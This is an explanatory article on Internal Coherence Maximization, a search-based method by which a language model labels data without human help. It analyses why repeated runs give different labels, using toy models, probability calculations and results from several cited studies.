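# Run-to-run variability of search-based self-labeling in language models

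## How a language model can label data by searching for coherence

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) is an algorithm that lets a language model label a dataset without human help. It searches for a set of labels, usually True or False, that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't break simple rules of logic. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The search starts with a handful of random labels and proceeds partly by chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different labels. How much they differ depends on how ICM scores a set of labels and how it searches for a good one.

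### The problem and the idea

Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by training it on examples that people have labeled, for instance by marking an answer as correct or choosing the better of two replies. This assumes that people can judge the examples correctly. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that models trained this way can copy the labelers' mistakes or learn to produce false claims that human raters like. They expect that these problems may grow as models take on work that people find hard to check.

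ICM belongs to a family of methods called unsupervised elicitation, which try to do without human labelers. These methods assume that a base model, trained only to predict text, already holds concepts such as mathematical correctness or helpfulness because its training text is full of them. Training then only has to draw the concept out. Asking the model a question with no examples in the prompt is often not enough to do this. On the three main benchmarks that Wen and colleagues used, base models prompted this way often did no better than guessing. ICM uses coherence to pick out the right labels. If a set of labels follows a single concept that the model has learned, the model should be able to infer any one of them from the rest.

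Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when nobody supplies information about the labels, it comes from pretraining. They prove a result for the case where a few true labels exist. Among a broad class of penalties on complicated labelings, penalizing those that are incoherent according to a pretrained model gives the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy, provided the model is the closest available approximation to the process that generated the data. For the case with no true labels, which is ICM's case, they offer only a conjecture. ICM also maximizes a similar objective, not the same one, so the theorem helps explain ICM's success but doesn't guarantee it.

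The concept must also be salient, meaning that the model readily picks it up as the rule behind the labels. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. As they expected, ICM did no better than chance.

### The score

Call a dataset with its current labels D, and write xᵢ for an example and yᵢ for its label. The first part of the score is mutual predictability:

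P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples)

To compute one term, the program fills a prompt with every other labeled example, adds xᵢ at the end, and reads the probability the model assigns to yᵢ. It does this for each example and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the highest possible total is 0.

An invented example about harmlessness shows which labelings do well. One user asks how to stop a neighbor's dog from barking. Reply A suggests talking to the neighbor, and reply B suggests poisoned meat. Another user asks how to lose weight fast. Reply C suggests a modest diet, and reply D suggests two weeks without food. The model must label four statements: "A is more harmless than B", "B is more harmless than A", "C is more harmless than D" and "D is more harmless than C".

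The labeling True, False, True, False follows one concept. If the model, given any three of these labels, assigns a probability of 0.9 to the fourth, then P(D) is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. The labeling True, False, False, True marks the safer reply as more harmless in the first pair and less harmless in the second, so each label is harder to predict from the other three. If the probabilities drop to 0.5, P(D) falls to −2.77, and the score correctly ranks this labeling below the first. But a model whose prompt contains only True labels will tend to predict True again. If it does so with probability 0.95, the labeling True, True, True, True carries no information but scores −0.21, higher than the first labeling.

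Wen and colleagues add a second term to rule out such degenerate answers. It counts contradictions:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c equals 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 when they do not. (The paper introduces c as a check for consistency, which suggests the opposite convention, but the sum only makes sense as a penalty if c flags contradictions.) The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

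where α sets how much predictability counts against consistency. Wen and colleagues always start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

With α at 50, the penalty is too weak to rule out the contradictory labeling in the harmlessness example. The sensible labeling scores 50 × −0.42, or about −21. The all-True labeling contains two contradictory pairs, which the double sum counts twice each, but it still scores higher, at about −10 − 4 = −14. These probabilities are invented, but the result is consistent with Wen and colleagues' observation that a search that only maximizes U leaves a substantial number of contradictions in place, which is why the algorithm also has a separate repair step.

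### The search

A program cannot score every possible labeling and keep the best, because there are too many. The training set for one of the tasks below has 2,560 statements, which allow 2²⁵⁶⁰ labelings, a number with 771 digits. The program also cannot settle the labels one by one, because each label is part of the prompt for all the others, so changing one changes every term in the sum. Other methods that label many examples together have the same problem. *Joint inference*, a method from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, also replaces an intractable exact problem with approximations.

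ICM's approximation builds up the labeling one example at a time. It starts with K randomly chosen examples, typically eight, and gives them random labels. About half of those labels will be wrong, but *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that examples in a prompt convey the format and subject of the task even when their labels are random. Without any examples, the model would see only the bare question. If the program gave random labels to the whole dataset, the noise would hinder the search.

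The program then repeats a short loop. It picks an example, which may be new or already labeled. Returning to labeled examples lets it correct earlier mistakes. Unlabeled examples that share a consistency rule with labeled ones are much more likely to be picked, for instance 100 times more likely. The program puts the current labeled set into the prompt and gives the chosen example whichever label the model finds most probable. The labeling step involves no randomness, so the same prompt and the same probabilities always yield the same label.

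The ConsistencyFix routine then repairs contradictions among the labels, such as when the search has earlier labeled "B is more harmless than A" True and now labels "A is more harmless than B" True as well. ConsistencyFix picks a contradictory pair at random, lists the combinations of labels that would remove the contradiction, computes U for each, and adopts the best one if it raises the score. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times before the program decides whether to keep the new label. If the program decided first, it would tend to reject a correct new label that contradicted several wrong old ones. Running the repair first means the old labels can be corrected instead.

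Finally, the program computes Δ, the score after the change minus the score before it. If Δ is positive, the program keeps the change. Otherwise, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. This rule comes from simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck early, but does so less often as the search goes on.

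In a test on 128 examples, Wen and colleagues counted between 2.0 and 3.9 rounds of this loop per example, depending on the task. Each evaluation of P(D) takes one pass through the model for every example labeled so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. A dataset of 256 examples takes about 33,000 passes even if each example needs only one round and one evaluation. Shrivastava and colleagues report that a search over 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end H200 processors. The amount of computation is probably one reason few people have published results from many runs.

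### Four tasks and their rules

Most of the evidence on ICM comes from four datasets, all recast as statements that the model labels True or False.

TruthfulQA collects questions that invite common misconceptions. One asks which cities get less rainfall than Boston, and the model must judge the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles do. In their blog post *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe the consistency rule as a ban on marking two different answers to the same question correct. Shrivastava and colleagues say the rule actually used relies on the golden labels, the benchmark's own reference answers: two answers with the same golden label must receive the same label, and two with opposite golden labels must receive opposite ones. Their example is a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint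 Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule forces all four to be True or all four to be False. If the model is sure about one of them, that settles the other three labels as well. Because the rule uses the golden labels, results on TruthfulQA depend partly on information that an unsupervised method should not have.

GSM8K-verification uses grade-school math problems with solutions written by language models, and the model has to label each solution correct or incorrect. In one problem, Arnel has ten boxes of pencils. The proposed solution calculates that he gave 40 pencils to friends and had 50 in all, so each box held 5. Two solutions with different final answers cannot both be labeled True, and in the version that Shrivastava and colleagues describe, two solutions with the same final answer must share a label. Both rules can be checked by comparing the final answers, without golden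 labels. The second rule is a little cruder than the benchmark's golden labels, which also take the intermediate steps into account, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step can count as incorrect.

Each example in the version of Alpaca used here pairs two replies to a user's request, and the task is to judge which is more helpful and harmless. For example, when a user wants a medium-level sudoku puzzle, one reply claims to have attached it and the other begins to explain how a sudoku grid works. The rule for the labels is asymmetry, which means that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. Read literally, the rule allows both to be False. Shrivastava and colleagues rule this out in their own simpler methods by marking the more probable statement True and the other False.

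The author gender task presents two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the statement to judge is that a particular one is more likely to be the man's. It uses the same asymmetry rule as Alpaca. Wen and colleagues chose it because models are much better at it than people are, so it can stand in for tasks where human labels would limit a model's performance.

Wen and colleagues report that ICM's labels work as well as golden labels for prompting or training a model on TruthfulQA, GSM8K-verification and author gender, and better than crowdsourced human labels on Alpaca.

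### Two kinds of accuracy

Such results can refer to either of two easily confused quantities. Label accuracy is the share of the labels found by the search that agree with the golden labels. Test accuracy is how well a model does on new examples after those labels have been put in its prompt or used to train it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026), which applies ICM to moral judgments, reports both. On its Norm Bank dataset of everyday moral judgments, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels were modestly but consistently more accurate than the labels themselves.

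The gap between test accuracy and label accuracy can be much wider. On Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues found that a prompt with one randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of prompts with golden labels. Random labels are right about half the time, so good test accuracy on this task is almost no evidence of label accuracy. Equally accurate labels can also lead to different test accuracy. Wen and colleagues compared prompts using ICM's labels with prompts using randomly perturbed labels of the same accuracy, and ICM's labels did substantially better on all the tasks they tried. They suspect that ICM's errors fit the model's own notion of the task in a way that random errors do not. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a similar control, with perturbed labels that match ICM's accuracy to within half a percentage point but are less coherent.

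Two labelings from different runs can be equally accurate and still produce models of different quality. They can also disagree on many labels and produce models with similar scores.

### Where chance enters

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. Two runs of ICM with different seeds can diverge at several points, and some differences can arise even with the same seed.

- The program draws the K initial examples at random, and their labels too.
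- It draws the next example to label, or to label again, at every round. This determines which labels are already in the prompt when the model judges a given example.
- When a change does not raise the score, a random number decides whether the change stands.
- When several pairs of labels contradict each other, ConsistencyFix draws the pair to repair first.
- The formula for P(D) treats the other labeled examples as a set, but a prompt has to put them in some order. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the symmetry their theory assumes, though they do not expect it to matter much when the examples are well mixed. *Order Matters* (2025) measures the effect of order separately from the effect of which examples are in the prompt.
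- Computers round numbers, and with rounding (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how parallel processors can turn this into small differences in a model's output. When True and False are almost equally probable, a small difference can change the label, and a fixed seed does not prevent it.
- Fine-tuning on the finished labels has a seed of its own, so one labeling can yield several different models. In a variant of ICM that Wen and colleagues designed for larger datasets, this kind of chance moves inside the search: the program splits the data into random parts, and relabels each part with a model fine-tuned on the others.

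## Why one score can have several stable labelings

These random choices matter mainly because U can have several local maxima, so runs with different seeds can end at different labelings. A labeling is a local maximum when every change to a single label lowers its score, and some local maxima score much better than others. Apart from the pairs that ConsistencyFix repairs, ICM sets one label at a time, so a run that has reached a poor local maximum cannot easily move to a better one.

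### A toy model with two concepts

The following toy model uses invented probabilities and leaves out the consistency rules, but it is small enough to work through completely.

Two concepts, A and B, give different labels to all four examples in a dataset, and each assigned label matches either A or B. The language model predicts each label from the other three. If 0, 1, 2 or 3 of those three match A, the model gives A's label a probability of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.95, respectively, and B's label gets the remainder. The model therefore gives A's label a slightly higher probability when the other labels all match A (0.95) than it gives B's label when they all match B (0.9).

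Take a labeling in which three labels follow A and one follows B. Each of the three has two A labels among the others, so its probability is 0.7. The odd one out has three A labels against it and gets 0.05. Mutual predictability is 3 × ln 0.7 + ln 0.05, or about −4.07. The same calculation for every case gives:

| Labels that follow A | Mutual predictability | U, with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.21 | −10 |
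| 3 | −4.07 | −203 |
| 2 | −4.24 | −212 |
| 1 | −3.84 | −192 |
| 0 | −0.42 | −21 |

There are two peaks with a valley between them, and the peak at A is the higher one.

Now suppose that all four labels start out random, and the program repeatedly picks an example and gives it the most probable label. With these probabilities, the new label follows whichever of A or B most of the other three labels follow. Of the 16 equally likely starting points, five have three or four labels following A, and all five end at A. Another five have at most one label following A, and they end at B. The other six are split two against two, and their outcome depends on which example the program picks first. If that example's label follows A, only one of the other three does, so the program switches it to B and later switches the remaining A label too. If it follows B, the run ends at A. So half of all runs end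 at A and half at B, although A scores higher. The acceptance test doesn't prevent this, because every switch on the way to either labeling raises U.

Once a run reaches B, it stays there. Changing one label to A's drops that label's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, which lowers U by 110. It also drops the probability of each of the other three labels from 0.9 to 0.6, which lowers U by another 61, for a total loss of about 171. At Wen and colleagues' starting temperature of 10, the acceptance rule would accept a loss that large about four times in 100 million. ICM would not even propose the change, because the most probable label for every example is already B's. Switching all four labels together would raise U by 11, but no step of the algorithm does that.

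The scores of the finished labelings also don't determine how many runs reach each one. If the two middle probabilities were 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0.4 and 0.7, the labelings that follow A or B throughout would have the same scores as before, but seven runs in eight would end with the A labeling. The split depends on how the model responds to a mixed set of labels, which the final score doesn't measure.

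The toy model starts with every example labeled, whereas ICM starts with a few and adds the rest gradually. This difference changes the point at which a run settles on one concept, but it doesn't remove the second peak.

### Rivals that follow another concept

In a real dataset, B could be any pattern that the model can easily continue. Canavan and colleagues built datasets to test whether such patterns displace the intended concept. One of these datasets, LIAR, contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political stance. Even when the prompt specified factual correctness, nearly every method they tested produced labels that agreed better with political stance. In another test, they took pairs of math solutions, one right and one wrong, and added to the prompt a character who agreed with one of them at random.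 The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the grammatical tense by less than two.

Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM itself. The closest method they tested was bootstrapping, which puts the model's predictions from one round into the prompt as example labels for the next. Like the other methods, it failed on LIAR. On a set of news-site comments, it was the only method that did not tend to detect toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. The experiments also measured which concept the labels followed, not whether that concept changed with the seed. If a rival concept is far more salient than the intended one, all runs would presumably follow the rival. Different seeds should lead to different labelings when the two concepts are about equally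 salient.

In a small experiment with free-form answers, Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, then rewrite its answers in light of one another for 2,048 rounds. The emotional answers kept their style, though they were only a quarter of the total, and the scientific answers drifted toward it until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues call this setup lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave less consistent results in the same direction.

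They also address the objection that a search for coherence could settle on any self-consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that a pretrained model has learned enough facts to make most such falsehoods less coherent than the truth, though they leave open whether this is enough to single out one solution. This gives reason to expect the true labeling to be a high peak, perhaps the highest, but some runs may still not reach it. In the toy model, A is the highest peak, and half the runs don't reach it.

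### One label everywhere

As the harmlessness example showed, a labeling can be very predictable without following any concept. The consistency rules exclude only some of these labelings. The rule "Two different answers cannot both be True" forbids marking everything True but allows marking everything False, as does the asymmetry rule on paired comparisons, read literally. In the harmlessness example, an all-False labeling with a probability of 0.95 for each label would incur no penalty and score about −10, compared with −21 for the sensible labeling.

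In their worked example, Wen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the two statements in a pair must have opposite labels, which excludes both degenerate answers. They find that removing all consistency rules often leaves the best results as good as before but increases the variance, because more runs collapse into degenerate labelings. How often this happens depends heavily on the dataset. Shrivastava and colleagues avoid the problem in their bootstrapping method by filling each prompt with equal numbers of True and False labels, a safeguard that ICM lacks.

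### Polarity flips

A labeling can also sort the examples perfectly into two groups but swap the groups' labels. If a labeling has 90% label accuracy, swapping its two labels gives one with 10%, though both labelings divide the data in the same way.

Some unsupervised methods cannot, even in principle, distinguish a labeling from the same labeling with True and False swapped. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to give confident, opposite answers to a statement and its negation. This objective does not determine which answer means True. When Wen and colleagues compare ICM with CCS, they therefore report the better of the two readings for each dataset. Canavan and colleagues also use the reference labels to choose the direction of their unsupervised probes. Neither approach works on a task without reference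 labels.

ICM has an advantage here because its labels are words whose meanings the model has already learned. Wen and colleagues expect a model to assign "honesty is more harmless than lying" a higher probability of being True than False, so the correct polarity should score higher than the flip. But the toy model still applies, with A as the correct polarity and B as the flip. Once enough flipped labels fill the prompt, the most probable next label may also be flipped, even if the correct polarity scores higher overall.

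The rule for paired comparisons does not prevent the search from flipping every label. Two statements with opposite labels still have opposite labels after both change, so the flipped version of a consistent labeling is just as consistent.

The rule that two different answers cannot both be True is more useful because it can rule out a labeling with every label flipped. If a question has three or more different candidate answers, at most one can be True, so at least two are False. Flipping every label would make those two True, which breaks the rule. If a question has only two candidates, one right and one wrong, flipping both labels doesn't break the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the GSM8K test set has this two-answer form, while the training set has more candidates per question.

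ICM may fail to remove a flip even where the rule forbids it. A flipped question with three different answers, one of them correct, contains one contradictory pair, which is counted twice for a penalty of 2. ConsistencyFix makes a repair only if it raises U. If changing one label in an otherwise uniform labeling lowers U by anything like the 171 units in the toy model, removing a penalty of 2 won't offset the loss.

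On TruthfulQA, the possible labelings depend on which of the two reported rules the program applies. The rule based on golden labels allows exactly two labelings for each question that has both right and wrong answers: the correct one and its flip. The labels for such a question are therefore either all right or all wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues point out a possible advantage for the correct labeling. In their example of four wrong answers about a European city, marking all four True makes the labels plainly contradict one another, so that labeling may be less predictable to the model.

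| Rule | Everything True | Everything False | Correct labeling, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired statements cannot both be True | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Paired statements must have opposite labels | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Two different answers cannot both be True | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if a question has three or more different answers |
| Labels must group answers as the golden labels do | Forbidden if a question has right and wrong answers | Forbidden if a question has right and wrong answers | Allowed |

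### Coherence as a joint probability

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory in which these peaks have a precise meaning. They define the coherence of a labeling by putting the examples in some order and predicting each label from the earlier ones only:

χ = log P(y₁ | x₁) + log P(y₂ | x₂, first label) + log P(y₃ | x₃, first two labels) + …

This sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the labels, by the chain rule of probability. The order of the labels makes no difference as long as the model's predictions are consistent with a single probability distribution. Language models satisfy this condition only approximately, and Qiu and colleagues say that bounding the error remains an open question.

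ICM's mutual predictability differs in that it predicts each label from all the others, including later ones. Qiu and colleagues compare it to pseudo-likelihood, the product of each variable's probability given all the others, which can stand in for a joint probability that is too hard to compute. They argue that the two measures nearly agree when the dataset is large and the model's predictions soon stop changing much with further examples.

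With few labels, joint probability and mutual predictability can differ a good deal. The toy model's four probabilities fit exactly one joint distribution, which gives the all-A labeling a probability of 56% and the all-B labeling 17%. The ratio between them is the product of the odds at each step as the labels change from B to A one at a time: (0.1/0.9) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.95/0.05), or about 3.3. Under mutual predictability the ratio is only 1.24, because for these two labelings the measure uses the first and last probabilities and ignores the middle two. If the middle two change to 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio of joint probabilities rises to 12.7, in line with A's larger share of the runs, while mutual predictability stays the same.

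The same distribution shows how labels can raise each other's probability. With no other labels in the prompt, it gives A's label a probability of 0.71 on each example. Each B label in the all-B labeling has a high probability only because the other three are in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues mention a similar dispute in philosophy, where critics object that mutually supporting beliefs are circular.

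### Why convergence in the limit does not make runs agree

Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, to find coherent labelings. The program repeatedly picks an example at random and draws a new label for it, using the probabilities that the model assigns given all the other current labels. Before each draw, it raises each probability to a power β and rescales the results to add up to 1, so β controls how strongly the draw favors likely labels.

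Suppose the sampler runs for N steps and we pick one of the labelings it visited at random. By their Theorem 4.2, as N goes to infinity, the chance of picking a given labeling becomes proportional to its joint probability raised to the power β, whatever the starting point. The theorem requires that the sampler can get from any labeling to any other through single changes that each have a positive probability.

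The proof compares two labelings that differ only in the label of one example. Because the order of the examples doesn't affect coherence, that example can be put last. Everything before it is then identical, so the ratio of the two joint probabilities equals the ratio of the two probabilities that the sampler uses to draw the label. If labelings occur in proportion to their joint probabilities (raised to β), the sampler moves from the first labeling to the second as often as it moves back, so the proportions remain stable. Qiu and colleagues present this as the usual convergence argument for Gibbs sampling.

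The theorem doesn't guarantee that long runs agree, and an example from the same paper shows why. A model chooses one sauce for burgers and one for fries. Mayonnaise on both has a joint probability of 0.3. Four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard with ketchup, have just under 0.175 each. Combining mayonnaise with another sauce has a tiny probability, ε.

The theorem guarantees a distribution over labelings, so two runs can produce different labelings even if both have converged perfectly. With β = 1, two such runs would pick the same pair of sauces only about 21% of the time.

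The sampler can also take a long time to move between labelings. If ε is zero, a run that starts with mustard and ketchup can never reach mayonnaise on both, and a run that starts with mayonnaise on both can never leave. If ε is 0.001, the theorem applies, but a short calculation gives an average of about 700 steps to get from the other sauces to mayonnaise on both, even with only two labels to set. If two runs of 100 steps start with one at mayonnaise on both and the other among the other sauces, they will usually still be separated in this way when they end.

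Raising β helps with the first difficulty but makes the second far worse. At β = 5, mayonnaise on both has about 79% of the probability in the limiting distribution, so converged runs would mostly agree. But the average crossing now takes more than 600 billion steps. Qiu and colleagues note more generally in their Remark 4.3 that a sampler can take longer to become independent of its starting point as β rises and the peaks become sharper. They do not guarantee that it will find the best labeling in a reasonable time. They keep β moderate and stop early because their preliminary runs occasionally collapsed and varied much more between seeds.

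ICM is even further from the theorem's guarantee because it always picks the most probable label instead of sampling one, which is the limit of Gibbs sampling as β goes to infinity. Every other label then has zero probability, so the condition that every labeling be reachable from every other fails. ICM applies its random acceptance test only after choosing the label, so the test can only reject changes, not propose them.

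In the toy model, when a Gibbs sampler with β = 1 is at B, it has a 10% chance of changing a label at each step, so it soon leaves. Over a long run, it spends more than three times as many steps at A as at B. If each step instead takes the most probable label, half the runs reach A and half reach B, and none ever moves from one to the other.

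## How much the initial labels matter

In the toy model, a run's initial labels determine its outcome in ten of sixteen cases. ICM should leave less to chance, because it gives random labels to only K examples and lets the language model label the rest. Early errors can still spread, because the prompt for the model's first choice contains only those K labels, and each label it chooses is then used in later prompts.

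### Choosing K

Wen and colleagues describe the choice of K, the number of examples labeled at the outset, as a trade-off between context and noise. They report that the model performs near chance when K = 0. In their preliminary experiments, labeling every example at the outset often trapped the search in a poor labeling, whether the labels were random or the model's zero-shot predictions (its answers when given no examples). A small K, such as eight, often struck a good balance.

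The result for K = 0 is a little puzzling, because the algorithm would label only the first example without context. By the ninth round, the prompt could already hold eight labeled examples. One possible explanation is that a model slightly biased toward True labels the first example True, then has only a True label in its next prompt, and keeps labeling examples True. Eight initial labels chosen by coin flip would usually prevent this, because they include both True and False in 254 of 256 cases.

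Labeling the whole dataset at random causes a different problem. With 256 examples, between about 44% and 56% of the labels would be correct in 95% of runs, so hardly any run would start unusually badly. But about 128 wrong labels would go into the prompts, and ICM would have to correct them more or less one at a time. With K = 8, about four of the eight initial labels are wrong, and the model chooses the other 248 itself.

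Starting with eight examples is also only a convention. Ecosyste.ms' *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)* (2025), a page in an index of open-source software, documents an independent implementation by Asankhaya Sharma that starts with 20 random examples by default. Its default seed is 42, so anyone who repeats a run without changing the seed gets the same initial labels and doesn't see the variation a new draw would cause.

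### Starting from golden, random and wrong labels

Wen and colleagues thought that ICM might collapse if all its initial labels were wrong, and that they had never seen it collapse only because such starts are rare. To test this, they ran the search on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, starting from golden, random or entirely wrong labels. They then used the finished labels as examples in a many-shot prompt and measured test accuracy. Random starts gave about the same average accuracy as golden starts, with slightly higher variance. Entirely wrong starts lowered accuracy moderately but did not cause a complete failure.

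Starting from eight wrong labels is a harder test than it may seem, because they form a small polarity flip and are as consistent with each other as eight correct labels. In the toy model, a run that starts with every label swapped never recovers. ICM largely did recover, which suggests that what the language model had learned about the word "True" outweighed the eight wrong labels.

Wen and colleagues credit the recovery to the iterative search, which can gradually correct a few bad labels. On TruthfulQA, they counted 2.5 rounds per example when labeling 128 examples, or 320 rounds in all. At least 120 of those rounds go to examples that have no label yet, which leaves at most 200 for revisiting labeled examples, fewer than two per example. The search probably revisits the initial examples more often than the others, since it can return to them from the first round on, and ConsistencyFix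 can change their labels too. But the earliest revisits happen while the prompt still consists mostly of the same bad labels.

Comparing golden and random starts also helps locate the source of the variation between runs. A golden start gives correct initial labels but leaves everything else to chance, including which eight examples get them. If results vary only slightly more with random starts, most of the variation comes from something other than errors in the initial labels.

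That inference would need many runs to be secure. Wen and colleagues' main results are averages over three runs. If this experiment also used three runs per condition, and results are normally distributed, one condition's standard deviation would be at least twice the other's in 40% of comparisons even if the true spreads were equal. The spread also matters to anyone who plans to run ICM once, because a moderate average drop could mean that every run did somewhat worse or that most recovered and one failed.

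The experiment covers only one task, TruthfulQA, and one small model. TruthfulQA makes it easier to recover from a bad start because its consistency rule draws on the golden labels, which can help correct errors; Alpaca would provide no such help. But a larger model might recover more easily than the small one, since ICM on TruthfulQA fell moderately short of golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter model and performed comparably to them with the 70-billion-parameter model.

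### The odds of a bad start

The initial labels are rarely all wrong. If the program labels eight examples by flipping a fair coin, each label is wrong with probability one half, whatever the balance of True and False in the dataset. The chance that all eight are wrong is 1 in 256. It would take almost 180 runs to have an even chance of seeing this at least once.

Less extreme bad starts are common. Of the 256 equally likely outcomes, 28 have exactly six wrong labels, 8 have seven and 1 has eight. That makes 37, or 14.5%, with at least six wrong. A set of three runs has a 37% chance of including at least one such start. The odds depend strongly on K:

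| K | All labels wrong | At least three quarters wrong | All labels the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 31.3% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 14.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 2.1% | about 2 in a million |

The last column shows starts with only one kind of label, which may lead to collapse. With K = 8, at least seven of the eight labels are the same in 7% of starts. Raising K to 20 makes all these unlucky starts much rarer, but the typical run then begins with ten wrong labels instead of four.

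These figures describe the labels as drawn. ICM runs ConsistencyFix on the initial examples before the main loop, which can change the odds, but there will usually be no inconsistencies to fix. In a dataset of 256 statements that form 128 opposing pairs, only about 11% of random draws of eight contain both halves of any pair.

The repair would matter much more if a program drew four whole pairs. Suppose that paired statements must have opposite labels, and that the repair always resolves a contradiction, correctly nine times out of ten. Coin flips give half the pairs opposite labels, and in half of those pairs both labels are wrong. The repair relabels the pairs whose labels match. Each pair then ends up correct with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. The chance of at least six wrong labels falls from 14.5% to 8.4%, but the chance of eight wrong labels rises from 0.4% to 0.8%, because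 errors now come in pairs.

### Why wrong labels can still help

Starting examples can help a model even when they are badly labeled. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) took prompts containing labeled examples, sixteen by default, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They used 26 datasets and models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance fell by five points or less for nearly all the models.

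In tests of two models on two types of task, examples whose labels were always wrong still helped. In three of the four combinations, they kept between 92% and 100% of the improvement that correct examples brought. In the fourth, classification with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, performance dropped by nearly ten points but stayed above that of a prompt without examples.

Other changes to the examples did more harm. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly, as it does in ICM. Min and colleagues conclude that examples help largely by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which labels are possible and how the text and labels are formatted. Four examples were enough for a clear improvement, and using more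 than eight added little. Wen and colleagues cite this work when explaining their choice of K.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on ICM's datasets. With two randomly labeled examples in the prompt, they recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and many-shot accuracy with golden labels. They made half of the random labels True and half False, but drawing each label independently gave similar results.

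The effect of random labels varies by task. On Alpaca, one random label nearly closes the gap, so the initial labels can do little harm. On TruthfulQA, four random labels raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points over zero-shot. On GSM8K, four raised it by about 10 points, but only to a ceiling of around 61%, while golden labels kept improving it, to about 68% with sixteen examples. On author gender, random labels made the model significantly less accurate than its zero-shot level of about 75%. If the initial labels cause large differences between runs on any of these tasks, they are more likely to do so on GSM8K and author gender, but Wen and colleagues' experiment with wrong starts included neither.

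Some evidence suggests that the effect of poor initial labels can fade. Shrivastava and colleagues found that it made little difference whether bootstrapping began with zero-shot predictions or with predictions from randomly labeled prompts. However, their method replaces its example labels in every round, while ICM keeps an initial label until a later step changes it.

Min and colleagues averaged over five draws of examples for most models, but an ICM run starts from only one, so the averages also don't show the full risk to a single run. With four examples per prompt, random labels lowered scores on classification tasks by 4.4 points, more than with any larger number of examples. Min and colleagues suspect that high variance was the reason.

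The prompts in the original ICM experiments ended in a stray space, which leads Llama models to predict a number next and may have made the initial examples less useful. Shrivastava and colleagues found that removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and accuracy with random labels by more.

Random labels can't indicate which concept the model should follow. On LIAR, Canavan and colleagues found that some methods, including randomly labeled prompts, followed political stance instead of factual correctness.

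Eight random labels may still fit one concept better than another by chance. Two unrelated, balanced concepts give different labels to about half of all examples. If they differ on four of the initial eight, the random labels for those four match one concept on at least three examples in 10 of the 16 possible labelings, five for each concept. When the two concepts are about equally salient, this difference in fit could determine which one the run follows.

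### Starting from the model's own predictions

Wen and colleagues' variant for large datasets has no random initial labels at all. Ordinary ICM must fit every labeled example into one prompt, which is impractical when a single example takes up thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The variant measures predictability by fine-tuning instead:

1. The base model labels the whole dataset zero-shot.
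2. In each group of examples that share a consistency rule, the program finds the label the model is most confident about and makes the others consistent with it.
3. The program splits the dataset at random into several parts, keeping each group together. For each part, it fine-tunes a model on the labels of all the other parts, uses that model to relabel the part, and repeats the repair from step 2.
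4. It merges the new labels, fine-tunes the model on all of them, and returns to step 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

Two runs on the same data therefore start from identical labels, apart from rounding differences. The variant also has no random choice of the next example and no random acceptance test, so the randomness comes from the splits and the fine-tuning. With five parts and three rounds, a run involves 3 random splits and 18 fine-tunings, each with its own random choices.

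Starting with zero-shot predictions for the whole dataset seems to go against Wen and colleagues' own explicit warning. Those predictions were also poor, with reported accuracies for Llama base models of about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K.

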